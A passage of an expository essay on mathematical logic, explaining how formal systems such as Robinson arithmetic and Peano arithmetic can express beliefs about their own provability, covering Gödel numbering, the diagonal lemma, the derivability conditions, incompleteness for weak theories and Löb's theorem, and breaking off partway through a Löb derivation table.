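# Formal machines and beliefs about their own provability

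## What it means for a formal machine to have beliefs about its own proofs

A formal machine is a program that lists the theorems of a fixed set of axioms and rules. Logicians sometimes treat such a program as a believer whose beliefs are exactly the sentences it lists. Most of those sentences are about numbers, but Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that sentences about numbers can also serve as sentences about proofs. A machine that does arithmetic can therefore have beliefs about what it does and does not prove. It may believe that it never proves a contradiction, or that it is one particular program. Whether it can do so without error depends on its axioms and on the exact wording of the belief.

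The logician Raymond Smullyan wrote a book of puzzles around this way of speaking, *Forever Undecided*. For several chapters Bp means "the reasoner believes p". Smullyan then turns to mathematical systems, where Bp means "p is provable in the system" (Gödel had used the letter B for *beweisbar*, German for "provable"). The results about reasoners have counterparts for systems. For example, a reasoner of Smullyan's type 1 believes every tautology, meaning every sentence that is true by its logical form alone, and believes q whenever he believes both p and "if p then q". The definition of a type 1 system is the same, with "proves" in place of "believes". No person is a type 1 reasoner, because there are infinitely many tautologies. Smullyan admits that the definition implies something like immortality, and asks the reader to imagine a reasoner programmed to believe each tautology sooner or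 later, which is more or less how a formal machine proves them.

The parallel between Smullyan's reasoners and formal machines has a limit. The reasoners visit an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose a native tells a visitor, "You will never believe that I am a knight." If the visitor trusts the rules of the island, he must accept that the native is a knight if and only if he never believes that the native is a knight. He can avoid this conclusion by doubting the rules. A machine with enough arithmetic cannot avoid an equivalence of the same form, because it proves one as a theorem.

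### Axioms, rules and theorems

A proof is a finite sequence of formulas in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. Church (2019), in *Provability Logic*, uses a standard logic with two rules. Modus ponens leads from A and A → B to B, and generalization leads from A to ∀x A. Robinson arithmetic, or Q, adds seven axioms about zero, successor (s, the next number), addition and multiplication:

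1. ∀x ¬(s(x) = 0)
2. ∀x∀y (s(x) = s(y) → x = y)
3. ∀x (x + 0 = x)
4. ∀x∀y (x + s(y) = s(x + y))
5. ∀x (x · 0 = 0)
6. ∀x∀y (x · s(y) = (x · y) + x)
7. ∀x (x = 0 ∨ ∃y (x = s(y)))

These axioms are enough to prove sums such as 1 + 1 = 2, which in this notation is s(0) + s(0) = s(s(0)). The fourth axiom turns the left side into s(s(0) + 0), and the third turns that into s(s(0)). Q has no induction. Peano arithmetic, or PA, keeps the first six axioms and adds induction for every formula φ: if φ holds of 0, and holds of s(x) whenever it holds of x, then φ holds of every number. The seventh axiom then follows from the others.

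Checking a proof is mechanical if a program can recognise the axioms. So a program can go through all finite sequences of formulas in a fixed order and print the last line of each one that passes the check. It will eventually print every theorem, but no finite wait can show that it will never print a given sentence. Logicians call a set that a program can list in this way recursively enumerable, and write W_e for the set that program number e lists.

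A machine is consistent if it never proves a contradiction (⊥). In classical logic, a machine that proves both A and ¬A proves every B, because ¬A → (A → B) is one of Church's axioms. A machine is sound, or factive, if everything it proves is true of the ordinary natural numbers. Soundness implies consistency, but the converse fails. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, gives the example of adding to PA the axiom that PA proves ⊥. If PA is consistent, the new axiom is false, but the enlarged machine is still consistent because PA cannot prove its own consistency and so cannot refute the axiom. The enlarged machine also falsely proves that it is itself inconsistent.

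### Numbers as names for sentences and proofs

For a machine to have beliefs about proofs, arithmetic needs a way to refer to them. One method gives each symbol a number, then codes a string of symbols as a product of prime powers. If 0 has the number 1 and = has the number 2, the sentence 0 = 0 becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Since every number has only one factorization into primes, anyone who knows the scheme can recover the sentence from 90, its Gödel number.

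The same trick, applied a second time, codes proofs. In Church's system 0 = 0 has a proof of three lines:

1. ∀x(x = x), an axiom of equality
2. ∀x(x = x) → 0 = 0, an axiom that lets a term replace the variable
3. 0 = 0, by modus ponens

Each line has a Gödel number, and the whole proof gets the number 2 to the power of the first line's number, times 3 to the power of the second's, times 5 to the power of the third's, which is 90. These numbers are enormous. If ∀, x and the two brackets have the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 8, the first line's number is about 1.6 × 10³⁰, and that is only the exponent of 2. Nobody needs to write these numbers out. It is enough that a program can check whether y codes a proof of the sentence with code x, and that the language of arithmetic can express any condition a program can check.

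Let Prf(x, y) be a formula expressing that y codes a proof of the sentence with code x. The provability predicate Prov(x) is the formula ∃y Prf(x, y), which means that some number codes such a proof. The formula for "I prove p" is Prov(⌜p⌝), where ⌜p⌝ is the numeral for p's Gödel number. For example, the sentence 0 = 0 has Gödel number 90, so the formula for "I prove 0 = 0" is Prov(90), where 90 abbreviates a zero with ninety successor signs in front of it.

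### Three ways to express "I prove p"

Prov is a long formula in the ordinary symbols of arithmetic, so it adds nothing to the machine's vocabulary. The facts of arithmetic determine which numbers it holds of. The formula includes a description of the axioms, so whoever writes it has already chosen which machine it is about.

One can instead add a new predicate symbol. Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, writes Bel(x), where x is a name for a sentence. Because x can be a variable, an agent with this language can generalise about its own beliefs. In Perlis's example, it can express that it has some false belief by saying "there is an x that I believe and that is not true". But a new symbol has only the meaning its axioms give it, which may be less than one hoped. A provability predicate has three standard principles, called the derivability conditions: if the machine proves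 a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable; provability respects modus ponens; and the machine proves that the first principle holds of itself. As an exercise in *The Unprovability of Consistency* shows, the formula "x is the code of a sentence" satisfies all three in PA, even though not every sentence is provable.

The remaining option is a modal operator, which attaches to a sentence rather than to its name, as in K(1 + 1 = 2) for "I know that 1 + 1 = 2". Gödel mentioned in 1933 that one can view provability as such an operator, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (Alexander, 2018) uses about the simplest version, in which the language gains a new atomic sentence K(φ) for every formula φ, and K(φ) is true exactly when φ is on the machine's list. Logic alone then imposes no connection between K(φ) and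 φ.

Operators give clean notation, but in their usual form they come without variables for sentences, so they cannot express "I have some false belief". Perlis argues that once a modal language can refer to itself in this way, it runs into the same paradoxes as a language with a belief predicate. A standard translation from operators to codes replaces "the machine proves", often written □, with Prov and the sentence after it with its numeral, so □(0 = 0) becomes Prov(90). *The Unprovability of Consistency* uses the box as shorthand for Prov and warns that this is a little misleading, because p seems to occur inside □p when only p's numeral does.

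### Four kinds of self-belief

With either notation a machine can have beliefs about itself of four kinds. The third has two versions, which differ in form.

| Belief | What the machine lists | Single or general |
|---|---|---|
| "I prove p" | Prov(⌜p⌝), or K(p) | a single sentence about one p |
| "I do not prove p" | ¬Prov(⌜p⌝), or ¬K(p) | a single sentence about one p |
| "I am consistent" | ¬Prov(⌜⊥⌝), or ¬K(⊥) | a single sentence |
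| "I am sound" | Prov(⌜p⌝) → p, or K(p) → p, for every p | general: one sentence for each p |
| "I am program number e" | K(p) ↔ ⌜p⌝ ∈ W_e, for every p | general: one sentence for each p, with the same e throughout |

"I prove p" is true if there is a single finite proof of p, whereas "I do not prove p" is true only if none of the infinitely many numbers codes a proof of p. "I am consistent" is the special case of "I do not prove p" in which p is ⊥. It is also an instance of "I am sound", because ⊥ is false, which makes "if I prove ⊥, then ⊥" equivalent to "I do not prove ⊥".

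Arithmetic has no formula that expresses the truth of its own sentences, so the machine cannot list the single sentence "everything I prove is true". Soundness instead needs a family of sentences, one for each p, of the form "if I prove p, then p". The machine might list some of these and not others, and Löb's theorem determines which ones it can list if it meets the derivability conditions.

The belief "I am program number e" is easy to confuse with the weaker belief "I am some program or other". Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, attributes the difference to the order of two symbols. In K∃e, the machine knows that some number fits its own knowledge. In ∃eK, there is a particular number that the machine knows fits. Similarly, a person can know that somebody has the key without knowing who.

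A general statement can also be true of a machine without the machine believing it. Smullyan calls a reasoner normal if, whenever he believes p, he also believes that he believes p. A normal reasoner need not believe that he is normal. To believe this, he would have to believe Bp → BBp for every p, including those he never comes to believe.

### Machines with some of these beliefs and not others

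Alexander identifies a machine with the list of what it knows and gives three trivial examples. One is a machine that lists nothing. It is sound, because its list contains no false sentence, and it does not prove p for any p, but it believes none of these facts about itself.

Another machine lists every formula, including "I prove p" and "I do not prove p" for every p. It also lists the statements that it is consistent, that it is sound, and that it is program number e, for every e. Its statements that it proves p are all true, and its statements that it does not are all false. The statement that it is program number e is true whenever program e also lists every formula. A machine's statement that it is consistent is therefore no evidence that it is.

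The third machine lists exactly the consequences of PA. It is sound but does not know that it is. For example, it does not list K(0 ≠ 0) → 0 ≠ 0, because the axioms of PA leave open whether K(0 ≠ 0) holds. It lists K(1 + 1 = 2) → 1 + 1 = 2, but only because it already lists 1 + 1 = 2. It does not list K(1 + 1 = 2), which the axioms also leave open. It does list Prov(⌜1 + 1 = 2⌝), because a proof exists and PA can verify it. The machine therefore believes "I prove 1 + 1 = 2" when the belief is a coded formula, but not when it is expressed with the operator K. Even in coded form, it never lists "I do not prove p" for any p, assuming that PA is consistent. An inconsistent machine proves everything, so PA could infer its own consistency from "I do not prove p", which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

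Machines with no logic at all separate the kinds of belief even further. A machine that lists only K(0 = 0) falsely believes that it proves 0 = 0, while one that lists only ¬K(0 = 0) correctly believes that it does not. A machine that lists K(φ) → φ for every sentence φ, and nothing else, believes that it is sound and has no other belief about itself. This belief is correct because K(φ) → φ could be false only if φ were on the list and false. But then φ would be a shorter sentence of the same form, so the same argument would apply to it, and sentences cannot keep getting shorter forever.

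None of these machines can draw even the simplest inference, which is why their beliefs stay independent of each other. Alexander is mainly interested in machines that know the tautologies and the axioms of PA, reason by modus ponens, know that they do these things, and are in fact sound. Under those conditions the kinds of self-belief are no longer independent, because a machine can know that it is sound or know its own number, but not both.

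### Is a list of theorems a set of beliefs?

An obvious objection is that printing a sentence is not believing it. A believer understands what she believes, acts on it and sometimes changes her mind, and a list does none of this. Perlis makes a version of this objection from within the field, arguing that treating an agent's beliefs as any set of formulas is "too lax" for some purposes, and that most formal theories of belief describe a timeless world without mistakes or new information. If an agent has exactly two beliefs, A and B, and then notices this, it gains a third belief, "I have exactly two beliefs", which is false. The belief "I have at least two beliefs" would have remained true. A fixed list has no before and after, so it cannot represent how the agent's discovery makes itself false.

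Alexander replies that the formal question does not require a believer in the full sense. The paper sets conscious and intelligent machines aside at the start, but asks the reader to suppose briefly that one existed. We could ask it to recite everything it knows in the language of PA with K added. Without outside interference, its answers would form a recursively enumerable list, so anything true of all such lists would be true of this one.

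This seems right to me as far as impossibility results go.

This reply is enough for impossibility results. If no list that meets certain conditions can contain both of two sentences, then no mind whose answers form such a list can assert both, whatever else goes on in it. The reply is less useful for positive results. Suppose we prove that some machine correctly lists "I am program number e". A machine that lists every formula also lists that sentence, so the proof leaves open whether the first machine knows its number in any sense that a test of self-knowledge would detect.

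## How few axioms a machine needs to speak about its own proofs

Raymond Smullyan invented a printing machine that can refer to itself although it knows no arithmetic. It prints strings of five symbols: ~, P, N and the two brackets. The norm of a string X is the string X(X), so the norm of PP is PP(PP). Four kinds of string count as sentences, and Smullyan simply stipulates what they mean:

- P(X): the machine prints X sooner or later.
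- ~P(X): the machine never prints X.
- PN(X): the machine prints the norm of X sooner or later.
- ~PN(X): the machine never prints the norm of X.

The machine is accurate, meaning that it never prints a false sentence. The interesting case, as the blog post *gödel’s incompleteness illustrated* (2017) explains, is ~PN(~PN). By the fourth rule, this sentence means that the machine never prints the norm of ~PN, which is ~PN(~PN) itself. So the sentence is true if and only if the machine never prints it. If the machine printed it, the sentence would be false, which accuracy rules out. The machine therefore never prints it, and the sentence is true. Its negation, PN(~PN), is false, so the machine never prints that either.

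A variant on the blog The Universe of Discourse uses no brackets. In it, NPR\*x means that the machine never prints xx, so the troublesome sentence, NPR\*NPR\*, means that the machine never prints NPR\*NPR\*. Both versions need only an operation that joins a string to a copy of itself.

The sentence PN(PN) behaves differently. It is true if and only if the machine prints it, so an accurate machine may print it or leave it out. (Löb's theorem removes this choice for machines that meet the derivability conditions.)

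Smullyan's printing machine has no axioms. Its language cannot express that ~PN(~PN) is true if and only if the machine never prints that sentence, so readers have to work this out themselves. A machine with beliefs about its own proofs would have to prove the equivalence itself, and the seven axioms of Q are enough for that.

### The diagonal lemma

The diagonal lemma states that for every formula F(x) there is a sentence ψ such that Q proves ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝). In other words, Q proves that ψ holds exactly when ψ's own code number has the property F.

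Church proves it with an arithmetical version of the norm. If a is the code of a formula A(x), let d(a) be the code of A(⌜A⌝), the sentence that results when the formula's own code number replaces x. A program can compute d by decoding a, making the substitution and encoding the result. Q can represent every function that a program can compute, so there is a formula D(x, y) such that, whenever d(a) = b, Q proves ∀y (D(a, y) ↔ y = b). The rest takes four steps:

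1. Let φ(x) be the formula ∀y (D(x, y) → F(y)), which means that the number d(x) has the property F.
2. Let ψ be φ(⌜φ⌝). By the definition of d, the code of ψ is d(⌜φ⌝).
3. Q therefore proves ∀y (D(⌜φ⌝, y) ↔ y = ⌜ψ⌝).
4. Written out, ψ is ∀y (D(⌜φ⌝, y) → F(y)). By step 3, Q can put y = ⌜ψ⌝ in place of D(⌜φ⌝, y), which gives ∀y (y = ⌜ψ⌝ → F(y)). This is just a long way of writing F(⌜ψ⌝).

If F(x) is ¬Prov(x), the lemma gives a sentence G, the Gödel sentence, for which Q proves G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝). The visitor to Smullyan's island could avoid this kind of equivalence, but a machine cannot.

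Q suffices because the proof uses only the value of d at ⌜φ⌝, so Q does not have to prove that d has a value everywhere, or anything else general about it. Step 3 contains "for every y", but it only compares y with one particular numeral, and Q proves the facts this requires. For each numeral m, it proves that every number is at most m or at least m, and that the numbers up to m are exactly 0, 1, and so on up to m. Buss (1998), in *First-Order Proof Theory of Arithmetic*, lists these facts, together with the correct sums, products and inequalities of numerals, as the axioms of a theory called R. Q proves all of R, and R is weaker than Q even though it has infinitely many axioms.

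### How Q proves "I prove 0 = 0"

The sentence 0 = 0 has code 90 and a three-line proof, whose code we call n. To believe "I prove 0 = 0", Q has to prove Prov(90), which is ∃y Prf(90, y). This follows by logic from Prf(90, n), so proving Prf(90, n) is enough. A program can check in finitely many steps that n codes a proof of sentence 90, and Q can prove the result of each step.

Q can prove facts about sums and products, such as 2 · 2 = 4. Axiom 6 turns 2 · 2 into (2 · 1) + 2 and then into ((2 · 0) + 2) + 2. Axiom 5 turns 2 · 0 into 0, and axioms 3 and 4 reduce the remaining sum to 4. Q can also prove that two numbers differ. If 2 were equal to 5, removing two successors from each side by axiom 2 would give 0 = 3, which axiom 1 rules out.

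Some checks run through all numbers up to a limit, for example to confirm that every line of a proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines. Q must prove which numbers those are. Suppose the limit is 1. By definition, x ≤ 1 means that x + z = 1 for some z. By axiom 7, z is either 0 or a successor. If z is 0, then x is 1. If z is s(u), then s(x + u) = s(0), so x + u = 0, and the same argument applied to u shows that x is 0. In Q, checking every x up to 1 therefore reduces to two checks, one for 0 and one for 1.

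The codes contain powers, but the language of arithmetic has no symbol for them. Gödel solved this by coding a sequence of numbers as the remainders of a single number. For instance, the pair (1562, 6) codes the sequence 1, 2, 4. The 6 gives the divisors 1 + 6, 1 + 12 and 1 + 18, and dividing 1562 by these numbers (7, 13 and 19) leaves remainders of 1, 2 and 4. The claim that 2² = 4 becomes the claim that some pair codes a sequence that starts with 1, doubles at each step and reaches 4 after two steps. This claim uses only addition and multiplication, and Q can prove that the pair (1562, 6) satisfies it.

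Together, these abilities let Q prove every true sentence of the form "some number passes this mechanical check", a property logicians call Σ₁-completeness. So whenever Q proves a sentence p, not only 0 = 0, it also proves Prov(⌜p⌝). Since Q proves Prov(90), it also proves Prov(⌜Prov(90)⌝), and so on without end.

The converse also holds, because the axioms of Q are true of the ordinary numbers. If Q proves Prov(⌜p⌝), then some ordinary number codes a proof of p. So Q proves "I prove p" exactly when it proves p. When p has no proof, Q can prove of each number separately that it does not code one, but these infinitely many theorems do not amount to a proof of "I do not prove p".

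### The three derivability conditions

Write □A for Prov(⌜A⌝) and T ⊢ A for "T proves A". The derivability conditions for a machine T are then:

- **D1.** If T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A.
- **D2.** T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- **D3.** T ⊢ □A → □□A.

*A Note on Derivability Conditions* (2020) credits the first two derivability conditions to David Hilbert and Paul Bernays and the third to Martin Löb. The previous section's argument about 0 = 0 establishes D1 for Q, and *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) likewise obtains D1 from Σ₁-completeness.

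D1 alone is enough to prove the half of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem that resembles the printing machine. If Q proved G, then by D1 it would prove □G. But G is equivalent to ¬□G, so Q would also prove ¬□G and be inconsistent. A consistent Q therefore never proves G, and so G is true.

The second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent machine does not prove its own consistency, ¬□⊥. The usual derivation needs all three conditions. The machine proves G → (□G → ⊥), because it proves that G is equivalent to ¬□G. By D1 and D2, it also proves □G → □(□G → ⊥). D3 gives □G → □□G, and D2 then yields □G → □⊥. The contrapositive is ¬□⊥ → ¬□G, which means that if the machine is consistent, it does not prove G. A machine that also proved ¬□⊥ would therefore prove ¬□G, and hence G. By D1 it would then prove □G as well, so it would be inconsistent.

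### Why D2 and D3 are harder for Q

D1 concerns proofs that exist, each with a code that one could in principle write out. D2 and D3 are conditionals that the machine must prove without being given any particular proof. For D3, this matters only when the machine does not prove A. If Q proves A, it also proves □□A, and □A → □□A follows trivially. But the derivation of the second theorem uses D3 with G in place of A, and Q does not prove G.

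In PA the argument for D2 is simple. A proof of A → B followed by a proof of A becomes a proof of B when B is added as the last line. The machine must prove that this always works, by showing that for any two numbers that code proofs of A → B and A, there is a third that codes the joined proof. The argument for D3 is longer because the machine must itself carry out the argument for D1. It must prove that for every number y, if y codes a proof of A, then there is a proof of the statement that y does so. Each separate case is an easy theorem of Q, but proving all of them at once normally requires induction on how proofs are built up.

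Q lacks induction and most of the algebra. *Finding the limit of incompleteness I* (2019) points out that Q does not prove that addition is associative. Adding two objects, a and b, to the ordinary numbers shows why. Let each be its own successor, and let a + m = a and b + m = b for every ordinary number m. For every x, including a and b, let x + a = b and x + b = a. With a suitable definition of multiplication, all seven axioms of Q hold in this larger system. But (0 + 0) + a is b, while 0 + (0 + a) is 0 + b, which is a. Since the axioms hold and associativity fails, Q cannot prove associativity. For the same reason, whatever Q proves about all codes of proofs must hold even if objects like a and b are among the codes.

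Whether D2 and D3 actually fail for Q is less settled than textbooks suggest. In 2010 Carl Mummert asked on a mailing list for the foundations of mathematics whether anyone had published a proof that one of the conditions fails. Auerbach (2010), in *Derivability conditions for Robinson arithmetic*, answered that the conditions certainly do not hold for Q and that D3 is to blame. In a message under the same title, Enayat (2010) passed on a more cautious reply from the logician Albert Visser. Visser knew of no published proof, and he noted that the question needs sharpening, since slightly different versions of Prov need not be equivalent as far as Q can prove. His guess was that D2 and D3 fail for every reasonable version. (Church states all three conditions for every extension of Q with a recognisable list of axioms, but proves only D1.)

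### Theories that meet all three conditions

PA⁻ is slightly stronger than Q. It has the usual laws of addition, multiplication and order, such as associativity and commutativity, but still no induction. Visser (2026), in *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson*, shows that PA⁻ satisfies D2 if one codes proofs so that any two sequences can be joined, but he does not obtain D3.

A natural next step is to allow induction only for bounded formulas, in which every quantifier has a limit, as in "for every x up to t". The resulting theory, IΔ₀, proves the laws of algebra but cannot prove that substituting a term into a formula always has a result. If a formula has k symbols and many of them are replaced with a term that also has k symbols, the result can have around k² symbols, so the number of digits in its code grows roughly as the square. Multiplication cannot produce such large numbers.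 The number 1000 takes 10 binary digits and 1000 · 1000 takes 20, whereas a number with 10² digits is around 2¹⁰⁰. Buss cites a theorem of Rohit Parikh which implies that IΔ₀ can prove "for every x there is a y such that …", with a bounded formula in place of the dots, only if a polynomial in x limits the size of y, and no polynomial limits the codes that substitution can produce.

S¹₂, which Buss introduced in 1986, solves this problem by adding an operation # with m # n = 2^(|m|·|n|), where |m| is the number of binary digits of m. For example, 1000 # 1000 is 2¹⁰⁰. Its induction is weak because it goes from half of x to x instead of from x to x + 1, and applies only to a restricted class of formulas. The theory is still strong enough to reason about polynomial-time computations, which include the ordinary operations on formulas and proofs. S¹₂ meets all three conditions, and Visser regards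 it as the natural base theory for the second theorem because Gödel's reasoning can be carried out in it without artificial detours.

Elementary arithmetic (EA), which is IΔ₀ plus the axiom that 2ˣ exists for every x, is more than strong enough to meet the conditions, and so is PA. The boundary below S¹₂ is not sharp, though. In the reply that Enayat posted, Visser reports that his student Andre van Kooij found a finitely axiomatized part of IΔ₀ that meets the conditions for itself. The result required an unusual treatment of syntax and a proof of D3 that differs from the standard one.

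### How the second theorem reaches Q

Without D2 and D3, the standard argument does not settle whether Q proves its own consistency, and a predicate that satisfies D1 is not enough to settle it. Bezboruah and Shepherdson, in *Gödel's Second incompleteness theorem for Q* (1976), recall that Feferman, Kreisel and Jeroslow had all found systems that prove their own consistency formulas, using predicates that are correct for each individual number.

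Bezboruah and Shepherdson settled the question by constructing a number system in which a false proof of ⊥ exists. Visser restates their result with a toy theory that has only two sentences, ⊥ and ⊥ → ⊥. Its one axiom is ⊥ → ⊥, and its one rule is modus ponens, which derives ⊥ from ⊥ and ⊥ → ⊥. The theory is obviously consistent, because the rule yields ⊥ only if ⊥ is already in the proof, so no line could be the first to state ⊥.

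But this argument assumes that a proof containing ⊥ has a first line that contains it. In Bezboruah and Shepherdson's number system, all of the axioms of PA⁻ hold, and one of the extra numbers codes a sequence that looks like this:

⊥ → ⊥, ⊥ → ⊥, ⊥ → ⊥, … … ⊥, ⊥, ⊥

The sequence starts with an endless run of axioms and finishes with a run of ⊥ that has a last line but no first line. Every ⊥ has another ⊥ before it and an axiom before that, so every line obeys the rule. PA⁻ therefore cannot prove that the toy theory is consistent. Q proves no more than PA⁻, and Q's logic includes everything in the toy theory, so Q cannot prove that Q is consistent. Induction would exclude the false proof, because with induction any property that holds of some number holds of a least number.

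This argument depends on how sequences are coded. Bezboruah and Shepherdson used Gödel's remainders and sketched a second coding. Visser adds a third, which codes a number m as the two-by-two matrix with rows (1, m) and (1, m + 1), and a sequence as the product of its matrices. He starts from a rich number system containing a long run of axioms followed by a much longer run of ⊥. He then removes numbers so that the code for the whole sequence remains but the code for the run of axioms is gone, and with it the place where ⊥ first appears. His version of the theorem still holds if one adds to PA⁻ every true sentence that consists of "for all" quantifiers followed by a formula without quantifiers.

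### Definable cuts

The other route to the theorem uses Gödel's own argument. Pudlák, in *Cuts, consistency statements and interpretations* (1985), calls a formula a cut if it picks out a nonempty initial segment of the numbers that is closed under successor. With full induction, such a segment contains every number. Without induction, a machine may prove that a formula J holds of 0, and of s(x) whenever it holds of x, but be unable to prove that J holds of every number.

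For an example in Q, let J(x) mean that (y + z) + x = y + (z + x) for all y and z, so that addition is associative among the numbers satisfying J. J(0) holds because adding 0 changes nothing. If J(x) holds, then (y + z) + s(x) is the successor of (y + z) + x, which equals the successor of y + (z + x). By axiom 4, this is y + (z + s(x)), so J(s(x)) holds too. Q proves both facts but cannot infer that J holds of every number. In the system with the extra objects a and b, J holds only of the ordinary numbers.

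J is not quite a cut, since a cut must also contain everything below its members. Robert Solovay's shortening technique repairs such defects by using one cut to define a smaller one with better properties. For example, if J is a cut and addition behaves well, the numbers x such that y + x is in J for every y in J are closed under addition. Further steps give closure under multiplication and then under #. *Characterizations of interpretability in bounded arithmetic* (2016) describes how this leads to S¹₂. Restricting every quantifier to a cut with these properties, so that "every number" becomes "every number in J", turns the axioms of S¹₂ into theorems. Pudlák showed that Q has such a cut. Visser finds the standard textbook's argument incomplete and recommends Rachel Sterken's 2008 master's thesis, which he calls almost free of gaps.

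Suppose Q proved its own consistency, meaning that no number codes a proof of ⊥. Then Q would also prove that no number in the cut codes one. Inside the cut, Q would have all the axioms of S¹₂ and the statement that Q is consistent. Since S¹₂ can carry out Gödel's reasoning, this is possible only if Q is inconsistent. The same method shows that if Q is consistent, then like PA it does not prove "I do not prove p" for any p.

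Bezboruah and Shepherdson's method works for R, where Pudlák's does not. It does not work for EA, which has enough induction to exclude the false proof, but Gödel's argument applies to EA directly. Pudlák's theorem says that a machine in any language is inconsistent if its theorems can be listed mechanically and it can reproduce Q together with the statement of its own consistency. Even proving the consistency of Q takes a fairly strong theory. PA is strong enough, but Zach notes in *The Second Incompleteness Theorem for Weak Theories* that Alex Wilkie and Jeff Paris showed EA to be too weak.

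### Whether Q's consistency formula means consistency

Georg Kreisel objected that these theorems about Q are irrelevant. He argued that a formula can hardly express provability in a machine that cannot prove simple facts about proofs, so Q's supposed consistency statement does not express consistency. Bezboruah and Shepherdson conceded the objection and called their own result "devoid of any philosophical interest".

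Visser thinks they conceded too much. Kreisel accepted that the same formula expresses the consistency of Q in a stronger theory. We can interpret the formula in the ordinary numbers and then ask whether Q proves it, just as mathematicians ask whether they can prove a theorem without the axiom of choice. Nobody thinks that dropping the axiom changes what the theorem means. The derivability conditions are also a poor test of meaning, since even x = x satisfies them.

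On the account of belief used here, Visser's answer is better, because the facts of arithmetic fix what Prov(90) means, whichever machine lists it. But Kreisel's objection identifies a real limitation. Q can believe "I prove A → B", "I prove A" and "I prove B", but it reaches each by checking a separate proof. As far as anyone has shown, it cannot infer the third from the first two.

Each machine in the table is assumed to be consistent. In the columns for D2 and D3, A and B may be any sentences, including ones the machine does not prove.

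| Machine | Axioms | "I prove p", for each p it proves (D1) | "If I prove A → B and A, I prove B" (D2) | "If I prove A, I prove that I prove A" (D3) | "I am consistent", or "I do not prove p" for any p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | seven axioms, no induction | yes | probably not | probably not | no |
| PA⁻ | the usual laws of algebra and order, no induction | yes | yes, with a suitable coding | not shown | no |
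| S¹₂ | the operation # and a weak form of induction | yes | yes | yes | no |
| EA | induction for bounded formulas, and 2ˣ always exists | yes | yes | yes | no |
| PA | induction for every formula | yes | yes | yes | no |

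## Löb's theorem and the limits of a machine's trust in itself

"I am consistent" is only one instance of "if I prove p, then p". A machine that cannot believe in its own consistency might still trust itself about many other sentences. The simplest case in which this trust goes wrong involves a reasoner who knows only propositional logic.

### A reasoner who believes he is always right

Suppose the visitor who hears "You will never believe that I am a knight" is a type 1 reasoner and trusts the rules of the island. He then believes k ↔ ¬Bk, where k means "the native is a knight". Suppose he also believes that he is always accurate, which means that he believes Bp → p for every p. *Forever Undecided* calls such a reasoner conceited. He can now argue as follows:

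1. If I ever believe k, then k is false, because k ↔ ¬Bk.
2. If I ever believe k, then k is true, because I am always accurate.
3. So I will never believe k.
4. That is what the native told me, so k is true.

The reasoner now believes k, and he also believes that he does not believe k. The second belief is false, whether or not the rules of the island hold. If they hold, k is false too. Smullyan calls a reasoner peculiar if he believes some p and also believes that he does not believe p. A peculiar reasoner can still be consistent, since a type 1 reasoner may never notice that he believes k.

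The reasoner used his belief in his own accuracy only once, in the instance Bk → k, and would have been safe without it. If a reasoner really is accurate, we can go through the same four steps about him and correctly conclude that the native is a knight. We can do this because we know that he is accurate, which he cannot know himself.

For a machine, the Gödel sentence G takes the place of k. Q proves G ↔ ¬□G, so if it also proved □G → G, it would prove both G and ¬□G by the same steps. By D1 it would then also prove □G, making it inconsistent. A consistent Q therefore cannot prove □G → G, and this argument does not need D2 or D3.

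### Smullyan's ladder of reasoners

Smullyan's stronger reasoners differ in what they believe about their own reasoning.

| Type | Definition | Counterpart for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | believes every tautology and reasons by modus ponens | propositional logic |
| 1* | type 1, and whenever he believes p → q, he also believes Bp → Bq | follows from D1 and D2 |
| 2 | type 1, and believes (Bp ∧ B(p → q)) → Bq for all p and q | D2 |
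| 3 | type 2, and whenever he believes p, he also believes Bp | D1 and D2 |
| 4 | type 3, and believes Bp → BBp for every p | D1, D2 and D3 |
| G | type 4, and believes B(Bp → p) → Bp for every p | D1, D2, D3 and Löb's theorem, stated inside the machine |

A type 1 reasoner draws conclusions by modus ponens, and a type 2 reasoner also believes that he does. When a type 3 reasoner believes something, he also believes that he believes it. A type 4 reasoner believes that this is true of all his beliefs. Every type 3 reasoner is also of type 1*, but a type 2 reasoner need not be.

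Every type 4 reasoner already believes each of the conditions that define type 4, so there is no need to define a separate type for those who know they are of type 4. As a result, a type 4 reasoner can prove about himself whatever we can prove about all type 4 reasoners by propositional logic. S¹₂, EA and PA are all of type 4.

Self-awareness makes self-trust more dangerous. If a reasoner believes k ↔ ¬Bk, then:

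- **Type 1:** believing that he is always accurate makes him peculiar.
- **Type 1\*:** believing that he will never be peculiar is enough to make him peculiar. He believes k → ¬Bk and therefore Bk → B¬Bk, so he can see that believing k would make him peculiar. He concludes that he will never believe k, and hence that k is true.
- **Type 3:** the same belief makes him inconsistent, because he notices that he believes k.
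- **Type 4:** believing that he is consistent makes him inconsistent, because he knows that being peculiar would make him inconsistent.

Smullyan finds the second result "a bit sad" because, although it would be arrogant to believe that one is never wrong, it seems quite reasonable to believe that one is not peculiar.

### Löb's theorem

All of these results involve a sentence equivalent to the claim that it cannot be believed. Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 covers trust in any sentence. Smullyan explains it with a type 4 reasoner who has rheumatism and hears of a cure on the island. His doctor tells him the cure will work if he believes it will. The reasoner trusts his doctor, so he believes BC → C, where C means "the cure will work", but he has no reason yet to believe C itself.

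A native then tells him, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, the cure will work." The reasoner thinks, "Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight. Then I will believe what he told me. I will also believe that I believe he is a knight, so I will believe that the cure will work. My doctor says that if I believe this, it will work. So if I believe that he is a knight, the cure will work. That is what he said, so he is a knight. Now I believe that he is a knight, so the cure will work."

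The native gave the reasoner no medical evidence. The argument depended only on the reasoner's existing belief that "if I believe C, then C is true", and it would have worked with any other sentence in place of C.

The diagonal lemma, applied to the formula Prov(x) → p, gives a sentence L that the machine proves equivalent to □L → p, so the machine does not need the native. If the machine also proves □p → p, it can prove p in twelve lines. The derivation below follows *The Unprovability of Consistency*.

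| Line | The machine proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → p) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | L → (□L → p) | line 1 |
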